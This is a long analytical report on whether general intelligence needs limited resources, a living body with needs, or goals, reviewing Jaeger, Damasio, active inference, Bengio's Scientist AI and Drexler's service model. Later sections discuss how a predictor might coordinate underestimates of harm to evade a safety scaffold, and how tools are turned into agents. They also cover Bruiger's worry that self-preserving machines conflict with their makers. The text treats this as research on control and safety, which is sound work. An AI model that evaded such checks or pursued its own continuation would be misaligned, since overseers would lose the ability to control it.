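Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves, but the solutions are stored in a gigantic look-up table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and rely on subgoals, such as completing one side. Griffiths argues that forming subgoals isn't a necessary part of intelligence, because a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. This is why Go experts find some moves by AI systems alien. They can't identify any purpose for the move beyond a slightly better chance of winning much later.

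Limited communication means that nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. If a robot were destroyed after uploading its memories, another robot could continue with those memories. Because people can't do this, they have had to develop language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals, which let each generation build on the last.

Griffiths expects a system without these limits to have "a different flavor of intelligence", not to lack intelligence. He expects machines to resemble us mainly where they face all three limits, as a space probe might with little power and a slow connection to Earth. But the limits don't fully explain general intelligence, because all vertebrates share them, as he notes, and only humans have developed science. Limits can explain why an already capable mind took the form it did, but not why it was capable in the first place.

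### The cost of thinking

In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out what it would mean to do as well as possible under a limit. They called it bounded optimality. The older ideal of rationality asks for the best action at every moment, which no chess computer can find. Bounded optimality asks for the best program that the machine can run:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

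Here $M$ is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on it, $E$ is the set of environments it will face, and $V$ is its expected performance in those environments when it runs program $l$. $V$ depends partly on how long the program takes, because the environment keeps going while the program runs. A chess program that finds better moves but runs out of time gets a lower $V$.

Wang regards this as an advance on Simon because it is exact, but he doesn't think it goes far enough. It selects a program from a given set, whereas NARS has to build a new process for each problem under unpredictable time pressure.

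Psychologists use a related formula to study individual acts of thinking. On the classical view a person should choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility. On the resource-rational view the person first has to choose how to think, which Griffiths writes as

$$\max_{c} \left[ \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x \mid a)}\, u(x) - \text{cost}(c) \right]$$

A computation $c$ is a piece of thinking, such as imagining a route across town. It produces estimates $p_c(x \mid a)$ of how likely each outcome $x$ is if the person takes action $a$, and $u(x)$ is how good that outcome would be. The best computation is the one that leads to the most valuable choice after subtracting the value of the resources it used. Read literally, the formula would reward computations that produce overly optimistic estimates, so it makes sense only if the estimates are accurate on average. Choosing how to think is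 also thinking and uses resources too, which creates a regress. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging the whole program from outside, including any time it spends deciding what to compute.

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) applied this kind of reasoning to quick choices. They assumed that people decide by drawing mental samples. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines one way the traffic might be, based on what she knows about the city, and notes which route would be faster. She can repeat this several times and take the route that was faster most often. The researchers asked how many samples she should draw before choosing.

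Suppose one of two options is right with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the chooser doesn't know which is which. Acting takes 1 second and each sample takes 0.1 seconds. A guess is right half the time, which gives 0.50 correct answers a second. A single sample points to the better option with probability 0.7 and to the worse one with probability 0.3. The chance of being right is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and dividing by 1.1 seconds gives about 0.53 correct answers a second. With three samples, the majority points to the better option with probability 0.784. That raises the chance of being right to 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61, but each choice now takes 1.3 seconds, so the rate falls to about 0.47. Taking one sample therefore gives the highest rate, and taking three gives a lower rate than guessing.

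The answer changes if thinking is ten times faster:

| Samples | Chance of being right | Correct per second at 0.1 s a sample | Correct per second at 0.01 s a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

When each sample takes 0.01 seconds, the best number of samples is seven. The best number also depends on the stakes. If every wrong answer cancelled out a right one, guessing would earn nothing, and the best number would be five even at the slower speed.

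Vul and colleagues calculated the best number of samples across the whole range of probabilities and found that it was usually very small. When wrong answers carry no penalty, the best number is zero or one unless acting takes at least 25 times as long as taking a sample. They also tried more flexible rules, such as stopping once one option was far enough ahead, and the results hardly changed.

This fits a puzzling pattern in data on human judgement. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the ideal statistical prediction. But individual answers vary widely, and their spread matches the spread of real baking times. Each person seems to have thought of one or two cases and answered from those. This may be a good use of time, even though it looks careless.

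The limit in this example explains why a quick, rough method is sensible, but it doesn't make the chooser any better at choosing. Someone with no limit on samples could draw thousands and be right almost 70 percent of the time, the most anyone could manage here.

### A drive to use less

Steunebrink and colleagues go further and propose that machines should want to save resources. They say every real machine has to economise on energy, time and input (the observations it takes in). Using less energy makes a machine efficient, and using less time makes it, in their terms, effective. Compressing its input amounts to learning, because a machine can describe its observations more briefly only if it has found a regularity in them.

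Curiosity is the drive to make this last kind of saving. The machine gets an internal reward when it learns to compress its description of what it has seen, for example from 1,000 bits to 800. It gets no reward for random noise, which it can't compress, or for a familiar scene, which it can't compress any further.

Steunebrink and colleagues also want machines to get faster at things they already know. Someone learning to tie shoelaces may need ten seconds at first and three after practice, without learning any new facts about laces. Their architecture, AERA, is meant to speed up in a similar way by translating reliable skills into faster code. They suggest that it work when people give it tasks, play under supervision when they have none to give, and "dream" while disconnected, processing what it has stored. They had a prototype, but the paper doesn't describe any tests of it.

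The title says that limited machines "are" motivated in these ways, but the argument is that designers should give them these motivations. A shortage gives a system a reason to economise only if the system is already trying to do something that the shortage prevents. A torch, for example, can run out of battery power, but it has no drive to save energy. Limits therefore don't produce drives by themselves, and anyone who thinks that intelligence needs both has to argue for each separately.

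### Whether a limit can help

There is a simple mathematical argument against the idea that limits make a system more intelligent. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies open to a system, a policy being a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Let $\Pi_L$ be the policies it could still carry out under some limit, and let $J$ be its score. Every policy in $\Pi_L$ is also in $\Pi$, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_L} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

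Removing a limit gives a system more options without taking any away. The system can still leave extra memory unused or answer before its time runs out.

Legg and Hutter give an example of how a limit can make an agent perform worse. In one simple game, an agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it should alternate between up and down. An agent that can't take its last action into account needs a slightly longer memory to learn this.

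However, the inequality applies to the best available policy, which a learner may not find. A learner that tracks more history may need more experience before it does well. A smaller set of policies is easier to search, so limiting the set can help a learner whose search time is also limited. A learner with unlimited search time wouldn't need that help. The argument also assumes that nobody reacts to the limit. A buyer who visibly has only £100 may get a better price than one who visibly has more money.

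Leaving those cases aside, a limit can help only when the training score differs from what we want, as it often does. Suppose we train a learner on 1,000 addition sums, hoping that it will learn to add. If it has room to store 1,000 answers, it can get a perfect score by memorising them and then fail on the next sum. If it has room for only 50, it has to find something like the rule for carrying to do well in training. Experiments with memory limits and bottlenecks test whether limits improve real systems in the same way.

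But the limit only made up for a gap in the training score. If the score had covered sums the learner hadn't seen, or had penalised long solutions, the memoriser would have lost no matter how much memory it had. AIXI, for example, has unlimited computation but still favours simple explanations, because its equation gives shorter programs more weight. A preference for simplicity is what helps a learner generalise, and limited resources are only one way to produce that preference.

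Preferring the shortest rule can also lead to mistakes. In Chollet's example of labelling points on a line, the shortest rule failed the test, while a longer program that stored both training points passed. A tight memory limit would have forced the learner to use the rule that failed.

### How tight the limit has to be

Every physical machine has limited resources, so anyone who claims that intelligence requires such limits has to specify how tight they must be, as the sampling example shows. A tenfold change in the resources needed for each sample changed the best number of samples from one to seven, and nothing in the calculation marks a point beyond which the chooser would stop being intelligent.

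Wang answers that whether resources are short depends on the task. A data centre has enough for arithmetic but not for an open problem in mathematics. This is better than any fixed threshold, but it makes the condition very easy to meet, because any machine runs short of resources on a hard enough problem. The demanding parts of Wang's definition are then that the system must manage its own resources and keep learning from whatever arrives, and a very well-supplied system could do both.

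Recent progress in AI also counts against a strict version of the claim. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and that scaling laws have predicted very well how capabilities improve with more computation. If intelligence depended on scarce computation, we would expect systems to have become less capable or at least to have stopped improving. Wang could reply that these systems have gained skill rather than intelligence, but that reply depends on his definition of intelligence.

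The growth in computation wasn't a controlled experiment, because algorithms were improving as well, and it provides little evidence about limits on memory or data. To make the claim convincing, its proponents would have to specify which resource must be limited and how much of it is too much, and predict what a system would get worse at if it had more.

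## The case that intelligence requires a body with needs

A torch that runs out of power works again once someone replaces the battery, but an animal that runs out of food dies. Some biologists, neuroscientists and philosophers think this difference explains why animals are intelligent and computers are not. On their view, a system can't be generally intelligent unless things matter to it, and nothing can matter to it unless it has a body that it must keep going.

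### How organisms differ from algorithms

The fullest biological argument comes from Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He finds three basic differences between organisms and algorithms.

Organisms make themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. In a single cell, metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins must fold to work, and they fold properly only under the right chemical conditions. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves the cell, and it is itself made of proteins and fats. Each process depends on the others, and they all stop if the cell stops spending energy. Jaeger concludes that staying alive is the cell's own goal, since nobody gave it to the cell. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its objectives from people, who can also store it, delete it and reload it without affecting how well it works.

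Organisms have no split between hardware and software. Engineers keep programs separate from computers so that one machine can run many programs. Genes look a little like a program, but the enzymes that read them are themselves products of genes, as if a tape had produced its own tape player. Jaeger argues that putting an algorithm in a robot doesn't remove the split, because engineers still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

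Finally, organisms live in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a large world, where information is scarce and sometimes misleading, and a creature has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, a target and a set of possible moves. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can, in general, work out what the problem is in a large world. To search for the relevant facts, it would need a way to choose where to look, and that choice would depend on what was relevant. Organisms escape this regress because their needs make some things relevant, such as the nutrients and poisons that even a bacterium can tell apart.

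The bacterium is an awkward example for Jaeger because it didn't work out for itself what is relevant. As he says, it has evolved mechanisms for this. If natural selection can give a bacterium a sense of what is relevant, it isn't obvious why training couldn't give one to a machine. Jaeger would answer that nothing is relevant *to* the machine, because it isn't trying to stay alive. But that answer makes his argument about large worlds depend on his argument about self-manufacture.

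### From self-manufacture to general intelligence

Jaeger's route from these differences to his conclusion is roughly this:

1. General intelligence has seven parts: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows.
2. Formal procedures can capture only the first three, and only some kinds of learning.
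3. Setting one's own goals requires agency, and agency requires self-manufacture.
4. Current AI systems don't make themselves, and they work in small worlds that people have defined for them.
5. They therefore can't become generally intelligent, however much data or computation they get.

He doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence, but predicts that if anyone creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory. He accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but doubts that the simulation could do everything an organism can. Even if it could, it wouldn't be building its own hardware.

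The conclusion rests on the last four parts of the list, but they don't all support it in the same way.

| Part of general intelligence | Why Jaeger thinks algorithms lack it | Could their behaviour prove him wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | It applies only in the real situations of living, social beings | Yes |
| Setting one's own goals | People supplied their goals, directly or indirectly | No, because what counts is where the goals came from |
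| Dealing with ambiguity | Every problem in a formal system is already well defined | Yes |
| Creating new representations | They can't step outside their code and data | Yes, at least in part |

Three of the four are abilities, so we can look for them. Jaeger wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, yet language models can explain jokes. He already accepts that algorithms outperform people at well-defined tasks, including intricate mathematical proofs. But the ARC-AGI-3 games have no stated goals, which makes them closer to his ill-defined problems than chess is, and GPT-6 Astra did well on them. A game still has a fixed set of moves, though. Jaeger could call the joke explanations and the game results mimicry, but if no performance could count against him, he is no longer claiming anything about what algorithms can do.

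The argument now depends on goal-setting alone, and Jaeger uses the idea in two senses. In the first, a bacterium has its own goal because the goal comes from how its body works. In the second, a creature can consider its goal and choose another, as a person can when changing career, but a bacterium can't. Self-manufacture might explain why the bacterium has a goal at all, but the ability to choose among goals seems much closer to general intelligence, and nearly all self-manufacturing creatures lack it. It is also doubtful that the origin of a goal affects how intelligent someone is. A mathematician who spends her career on problems that other people set doesn't seem less intelligent than one who chooses her own.

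### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ask a narrower question, which is whether language models are agents. They use three conditions that Barandiaran had developed with other colleagues in 2009:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** keeping itself going gives the system its own standards of success and failure.
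- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what it does, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to meet those standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism keeps producing the bacterium, sugar is good for it because sugar keeps that metabolism going, and the bacterium itself does the swimming. The third condition is needed because a nurse may do exactly what a hospital patient's body requires, and in that case the patient isn't the one acting.

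Barandiaran and Almendros judge that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A model doesn't sustain itself, because people and their equipment keep it running. It also isn't clear whether the agent would be the text being processed, the trained network or the hardware. A model also has no standards of its own, because developers choose the error that training reduces, and nothing happens to the model if it fails. On the third condition, a model only responds to prompts, but what it writes becomes part of its next input. Adding memory, planning and tools lets it direct more of what happens.

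One piece of their evidence now looks weak. They say that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier work when asked, but never notices them unprompted. Patel's example of a model that drops a mistaken approach to a maths problem and starts again contradicts this. They could reply that the model learned to do this from human text and from rewards that people designed. Their objection would then be about where the model's standards came from, as Jaeger's was.

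They also allow that the self-sustaining thing could be something other than a metabolism. A person is partly a network of habits that maintain one another, and a philosopher who wants to write a good paper is serving that identity more than her metabolism. If habits can ground agency in people, an artificial system with self-sustaining habits might also qualify as an agent, without being alive.

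Barandiaran and Almendros, who call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", report that leading models match or exceed human accuracy on many reasoning tests. Unlike Jaeger, they don't conclude that language models must be limited in ability, and they leave open the empirical question of whether models can at least operate as if they were agents. A system could fail all three of their conditions and still answer every question we ask it. Their conditions are also much stricter than the devaluation test, which shows that a rat is goal-directed without referring to its metabolism.

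### What self-manufacture adds

Functionalism is the philosophical view that something is a thought because of what it does, not what it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject this view, illustrate it with someone who reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep rain off, and so takes one. For a functionalist, the thinking consists of that inference, and a computer that made it from a weather feed would be thinking too.

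A functionalist can ask what self-manufacture adds to performance. Suppose two systems would produce the same proofs, plans and designs in every situation, but one grows its own parts and the other runs in a data centre. The first can do nothing that the second can't, except grow its parts, so self-manufacture isn't part of the ability to do the rest.

Jaeger would deny that the second system could exist. His claim is then a causal one, that nothing could acquire these abilities without self-manufacture, and it needs evidence about particular abilities. Barandiaran and Almendros reply instead that an output isn't necessarily an action. Reaching for a bike is an action, but being blown against it by the wind is not. They are right, but this distinction only tells us which systems are agents, and doesn't tell us which are capable.

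Another reply, from Bruiger (2021) in *What is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that an AI's intelligence belongs to its creators unless the AI is an artificial organism. This is reasonable for a pocket calculator but much less convincing for AlphaZero, which discovered opening sequences in Go that its creators had never given it. The creators deserve credit for building AlphaZero, but that doesn't make them the source of knowledge they didn't have. Bruiger warns that a machine pursuing its own existence might come into conflict with the people who made it, and he does not recommend building artificial organisms.

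### Needs and meaning

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues from needs rather than self-manufacture. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out the question "whose goals?" They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have the overriding goal of preserving itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, keeping internal states such as temperature within the range they need to survive. In creatures with minds, feelings such as hunger and pain indicate how well this is going and so guide behaviour.

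Damasio uses this to build a theory of what makes information meaningful. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) says that sense-data become meaningful when they bear on "the maintenance and integrity of the sensing system". The paper compares its design to a creature that has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer and drink one now and then to control its alertness. An ordinary image classifier can label the same cups, but a wrong label has no effect on it. A mistake could make the creature drowsy, which will lead it to make more mistakes.

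Man and Damasio are more hopeful about machines than Jaeger is. They think engineers could build vulnerable machines with soft bodies, and Man and colleagues have tried the idea in a small simulated network whose classifications could affect its own rate of learning. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio said that a computer "is not at risk of dying, provided it has electricity". He accepted that someone could destroy a robot with an axe, but contrasted its on-off switch with a body that grows, ages and dies. When asked, he said engineers could program decay into a robot. He was talking mainly about consciousness, which he thinks depends on feelings. He thinks bacteria have a kind of intelligence but no feelings, so his theory of consciousness doesn't imply that intelligence needs feelings.

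"Meaning" can refer to how much something matters to someone, or to what it is about. Damasio gives a good account of the first. But a radiologist who sees a shadow on a stranger's lung knows what it indicates, even though her own body is in no danger. Damasio could say that she cares about the stranger because she knows what illness feels like, and that may well be true, but it doesn't explain how she can tell a tumour from an old scar. His theory is therefore better at explaining why an animal would use its intelligence than at explaining what the animal can understand.

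### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with others, expresses the idea of staying within safe limits mathematically. It describes an organism as having a generative model, which is a set of beliefs about the state of the world and the observations it will produce. The model gives each observation $o$ a probability $p(o)$, and the observation's surprise is $-\ln p(o)$, the same formula as a language model's loss in pretraining. A normal body temperature with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and a dangerously low one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9.

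The organism can reduce surprise by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. If you feel cold in a room you believed was heated, you can conclude that the heating is off, which explains the cold but doesn't warm you up. The organism's model also includes preferences, represented as high probabilities for the observations it needs, such as warmth. You can't satisfy these by changing your beliefs about the heating, so you put on a coat. Calculating surprise exactly is often impossible because it requires averaging over too many possible states of the world, so in practice these models minimise a quantity that is easier to calculate, called free energy.

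To choose a plan $\pi$, the agent looks for the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\left[-\ln p(o)\right] - I(\pi)$$

- $q(o \mid \pi)$ is how likely the agent thinks each observation is if it follows the plan.
- $p(o)$ is now the probability that its preferences give to that observation, so the first term is how far the agent expects to be from what it prefers.
- $I(\pi)$ is how much it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

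*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that tells it where the cheese is. Suppose it has two moves, can't leave an arm after entering it, and doesn't know at the start which arm has the cheese. Its preferences give cheese a probability of 0.78, a shock 0.02 and each of the two possible cues 0.10. The surprise is then 0.25 for cheese, 3.91 for a shock and 2.30 for either cue.

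If the agent guesses, it gets either cheese twice or a shock twice, with an average total surprise of 4.16. If it visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, the total is 2.30 + 0.25 = 2.55. Both plans reveal where the cheese is, and subtracting the value of that information, ln 2 or 0.69, gives a $G$ of 3.47 for guessing and 1.86 for visiting the cue. The agent chooses the lower value and visits the cue. A learner that maximised reward could reach the same decision. The information term matters when two plans are equally pleasant, because the agent then picks the one it will learn more from.

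An animal's preferences come from what keeps it alive, but a programmer sets the preferences of the agent in the maze, and the mathematics works equally well for both. Wilson and colleagues define agency as acting on one's own beliefs and desires, in a way that follows rationally from them and that an observer can trace. A small program can meet this definition without making or maintaining itself. Active inference is therefore compatible with the view that intelligence needs a living body, but doesn't by itself support it.

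The forum post *The two conceptions of Active Inference* attributes much of the confusion about active inference to its use as both a design for intelligent systems and a general account of agency. According to *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022), the general account can model anything that persists as a distinct thing. That includes stones, so fitting the account is not evidence of intelligence.

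### Learning by acting

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues (2024) make a more specific criticism of AI. They accept that brains and generative AI systems both learn models that predict their inputs. But they argue that a living creature's model must predict and control the sensory effects of its own actions, which lets the creature intervene in the world and keep testing its best model. They consider this essential to genuine understanding, and think that systems that learn passively lack it.

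Intervention provides evidence about causes that watching doesn't. Someone who only watches a barometer will see the needle fall before storms, and might wonder whether the needle causes them. Pushing the needle down by hand settles the question. A passive learner can still get some of this evidence from text that reports other people's experiments, but it can't choose which experiment to run next.

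In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) answered an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that language models are an unusual kind of active-inference agent. Training reduces a model's prediction error, as perception does in active inference. The model's outputs also change the world, because people publish the text, carry out the plans and pick up the ideas. Some of the results end up on the internet and then in the training data of a later model. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that passivity is a matter of degree. An animal sees the effects of a movement at once, whereas the effects of a language model's output might not reach a model until the next round of training, a year or so later. They expected developers to shorten this delay, for example by training models on their conversations with users, and predicted that this would make the models more like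 agents.

Kulveit and colleagues are right that a language model's outputs can affect its future inputs, but active inference requires more than that for action. A river carves the bed that later directs its flow, but it doesn't take a particular course in order to direct that flow. A language model would have to select its outputs because of what they would lead to, and training on old text doesn't directly train it to do this. The model that learns from the results is also usually not the one that wrote the text, so they have to treat a series of similar models as a single agent.

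Reinforcement learning in a software environment is a better answer to Pezzulo and colleagues, because it lets a model learn from the consequences of its own actions. Their criticism applies fully only to models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Those models lack the chance to intervene, which doesn't require a body that can die.

### Embodiment without life

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers on how their fields could help each other. They hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient) to create generally intelligent agents". Their reasons are that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human intelligence is continuous with the embodied intelligence of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees.

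Bakshi's objection about a sample of one applies to the first reason. The second shows how intelligence evolved but doesn't rule out other ways it could arise. The hypothesis is also much weaker than Jaeger's claim. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it acts autonomously, senses the results and keeps its identity over time. A character in a rich enough video game could qualify, although it would have no metabolism and nothing to fear.

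They add that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already be showing, to "actual" general intelligence. But they don't name a task that would distinguish them. If a system with simulated general intelligence could do or learn as wide a range of things as one with the actual kind, it would meet this report's definition of general intelligence. "Actual" would then describe something other than ability, perhaps agency or experience.

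Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, question whether general intelligence must take the form of an agent. They agree with Jaeger that only self-producing systems are fully autonomous and that all such systems today are organisms, and they regard the agency of language models as a facade. Yet they draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers may be copying agents only because humans are agents, and that intelligence might instead emerge from networks, materials or models of the world with no agent in charge. They criticise active inference on the same grounds, arguing that words such as "belief" and "preference" add nothing to the mathematics and can mislead people about what a system is doing.

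They haven't shown that such an intelligence is possible, and they present it as a direction for research. But their position is consistent, and they identify the claim that the biological argument most needs to defend, which is that intelligence requires agency. Someone can accept all of Jaeger's reasons why a bacterium is an agent and a language model is not, and still expect the language model, not the bacterium, to learn chemistry.

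## The case that intelligence requires neither, and the reply that goals follow

Gardner and Baulin left open whether anyone could build a general intelligence that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is trying to build one. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, works on the principle that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world turns out. If that is right, intelligence doesn't require goals. It doesn't require limited resources either, because Bengio's design is supposed to become more accurate with more computing power.

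Critics of this view mostly accept that a system could know a great deal without having goals. But they doubt that it would be as clever as a system that acts, or that people would leave it without goals.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the design Scientist AI and divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world, and someone with locked-in syndrome has none, however clever they are. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs is not, if training only makes its probabilities more accurate. If its builders doubled the penalty for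 mistakes about cats, the sorting program would have a slight preference. The plan is to keep the intelligence, reduce the affordances to giving probabilities, and remove goal-directedness.

One component of the design is a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data and gives each theory a weight:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(T)} \, P(D \mid T)$$

- $T$ is a theory and $D$ is the data.
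- $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits.
- $P(D \mid T)$ is how probable the data would be if the theory were true.

The other component is an inference machine. It answers questions by averaging the theories' answers according to their weights:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D) \, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Here $X$ is the question and $Y$ a possible answer. Suppose there are two theories about a new drug. The first takes 10 bits to state and gave the trial results a probability of 0.1. The second takes 12 bits and gave them a probability of 0.8. The two extra bits divide the second theory's weight by four, so the theories are weighted 0.1 to 0.2, or one third and two thirds. If the drug harms 1% of patients under the first theory and 40% under the second, the system estimates a patient's risk at about 27%. A system that had settled on the simpler theory would have estimated 1%, and Bengio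 and colleagues regard that sort of overconfidence as a danger in itself.

The Scientist AI is close to Hutter's AIXI with the goals taken out. It computes probabilities and stops there, whereas AIXI goes on to look for the most rewarding action. In AIXI's equation, the part that predicts is separate from the part that chooses actions, and works without it. But AIXI has unlimited computation, so we can't infer from this whether the separation is practical.

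No real machine can add up every theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to estimate the answer. It can learn partly from imaginary cases that the world model generates. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on as many simulated games as its builders have the computing power to run. Bengio and colleagues hope to need real data mainly for finding the right theories, and much less of it than training a language model requires.

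The Scientist AI also treats text differently than a language model does. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people would write, including their lies and wishes. The Scientist AI has to infer why someone wrote a text, and one possible explanation is that the text is true. If a diarist writes that he is terrified of dying, the system should learn something about the diarist without learning to talk like him.

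Several other measures are meant to keep preferences out. The training objective is fixed in advance and has a single best solution, so a fully trained system would have no freedom to slant its answers. The system keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist, so that an election forecast, for example, leaves out the effect of publishing it.

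Such a system could still help with research by working out which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. A person could then run the experiment. But Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, doing it, and feeding in the results.

### What the 2026 theorem covers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means the system may learn to predict the consequences of its own forecasts, but nothing in training may favour a predictor because of what its forecasts bring about. For instance, developers can't release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true, because a version could be selected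 for making its own forecasts come true.

Around the predictor is an ordinary program, the scaffold, which decides what to release. It asks the predictor how much harm an answer is likely to cause, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. A predictor counts as dangerous if the risk of a specified harm remains above a threshold despite this check. To get past the check, it would usually have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. The main theorem is

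$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}$$

- $Q$ is a predictor, and $\nu_t$ gives the probability of each predictor that training might have produced by step $t$.
- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, if we pick predictors at random from those that training could start with.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share.

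If, at every level of loss, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, then the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. I invented these numbers because the paper gives an argument that both quantities are small, but no measurements of them.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because coordinated errors are very rare among all the ways a predictor could be wrong. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training receives no signal about consequences and so does not directly favor dangerous predictors. The second argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge, features that do affect training might happen to correlate with being dangerous. They suggest experiments to look for this. They leave out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and any agent that someone builds around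 the predictor. They also specify what a method for separating facts from people's claims would have to do, but don't supply a finished algorithm.

The theorem also addresses only the predictor's danger, and a predictor that answered "fifty-fifty" to everything would be harmless but useless. The paper argues separately that the predictor's answers approach the correct probabilities as computation increases. This depends on assumptions that still need testing, such as that a system trained mostly on people's claims will learn to judge whether they are true. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA was donating computing power to train and evaluate the core components at scale. The Scientist AI is a serious proposal for intelligence without goals, but it won't be an example of it until that work produces a capable system.

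### General ability as a set of services

Bengio puts general ability into one predictor. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that it needn't be in any single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit board, and then stops. It may search extensively for the best circuit, but it has no goal for what happens to the board afterwards. The services together are general because some of them develop new services for jobs that no existing service can do.

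Drexler argued that general ability doesn't depend on agents, though he didn't deny that people could also build them. In AI research, the process that produces a skill is usually separate from the product that has it. We tend to picture an advanced AI as one mind that improves as it goes along because a child learns and acts with the same brain. Researchers could automate the process that produces skills one step at a time, and AI would then be improving AI without any single system that had the goal of improving itself.

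Together, the services could meet this report's definition of general intelligence, but coordinating them is difficult. Building a factory, for example, requires deciding which services to use, in what order, and what to do if the site floods. If a person makes these decisions, that person supplies the goal and the work proceeds at a human pace. A service that makes them instead begins to look like an agent.

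AI services have also turned out to be less separate than Drexler suggested, since a single language model can translate, write code and plan. This counts against his picture of many specialised systems but not against his point about goals, because a general model that does one bounded job at a time is still providing services in his sense.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems like these will lose to agents. The essay argues against relying on "tool AI", the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's term for software that works out what to do and leaves a person to do it. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky observed that tools and agents can both start by calculating which action would score best, after which the tool displays the action and the agent carries it out. He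 meant this to be reassuring, but it also shows that a developer would have to change little to turn a tool into an agent.

Gwern's economic argument is that people slow programs down. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed. Human judgement was once an advantage in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, but Gwern says that by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Bengio acknowledged to the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the world "is demanding and building" agents with goals, and suggested using his predictor to monitor them.

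This is a good reason to expect agents, but it is about usefulness. Gwern's other argument is about intelligence itself: choosing what to read, compute or test is already a kind of action, and a system that chooses well will learn more. The choices come at several levels:

- while answering, which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to think
- during training, which examples to learn from
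- in design, what kind of network to build
- in the world, which experiment to run next

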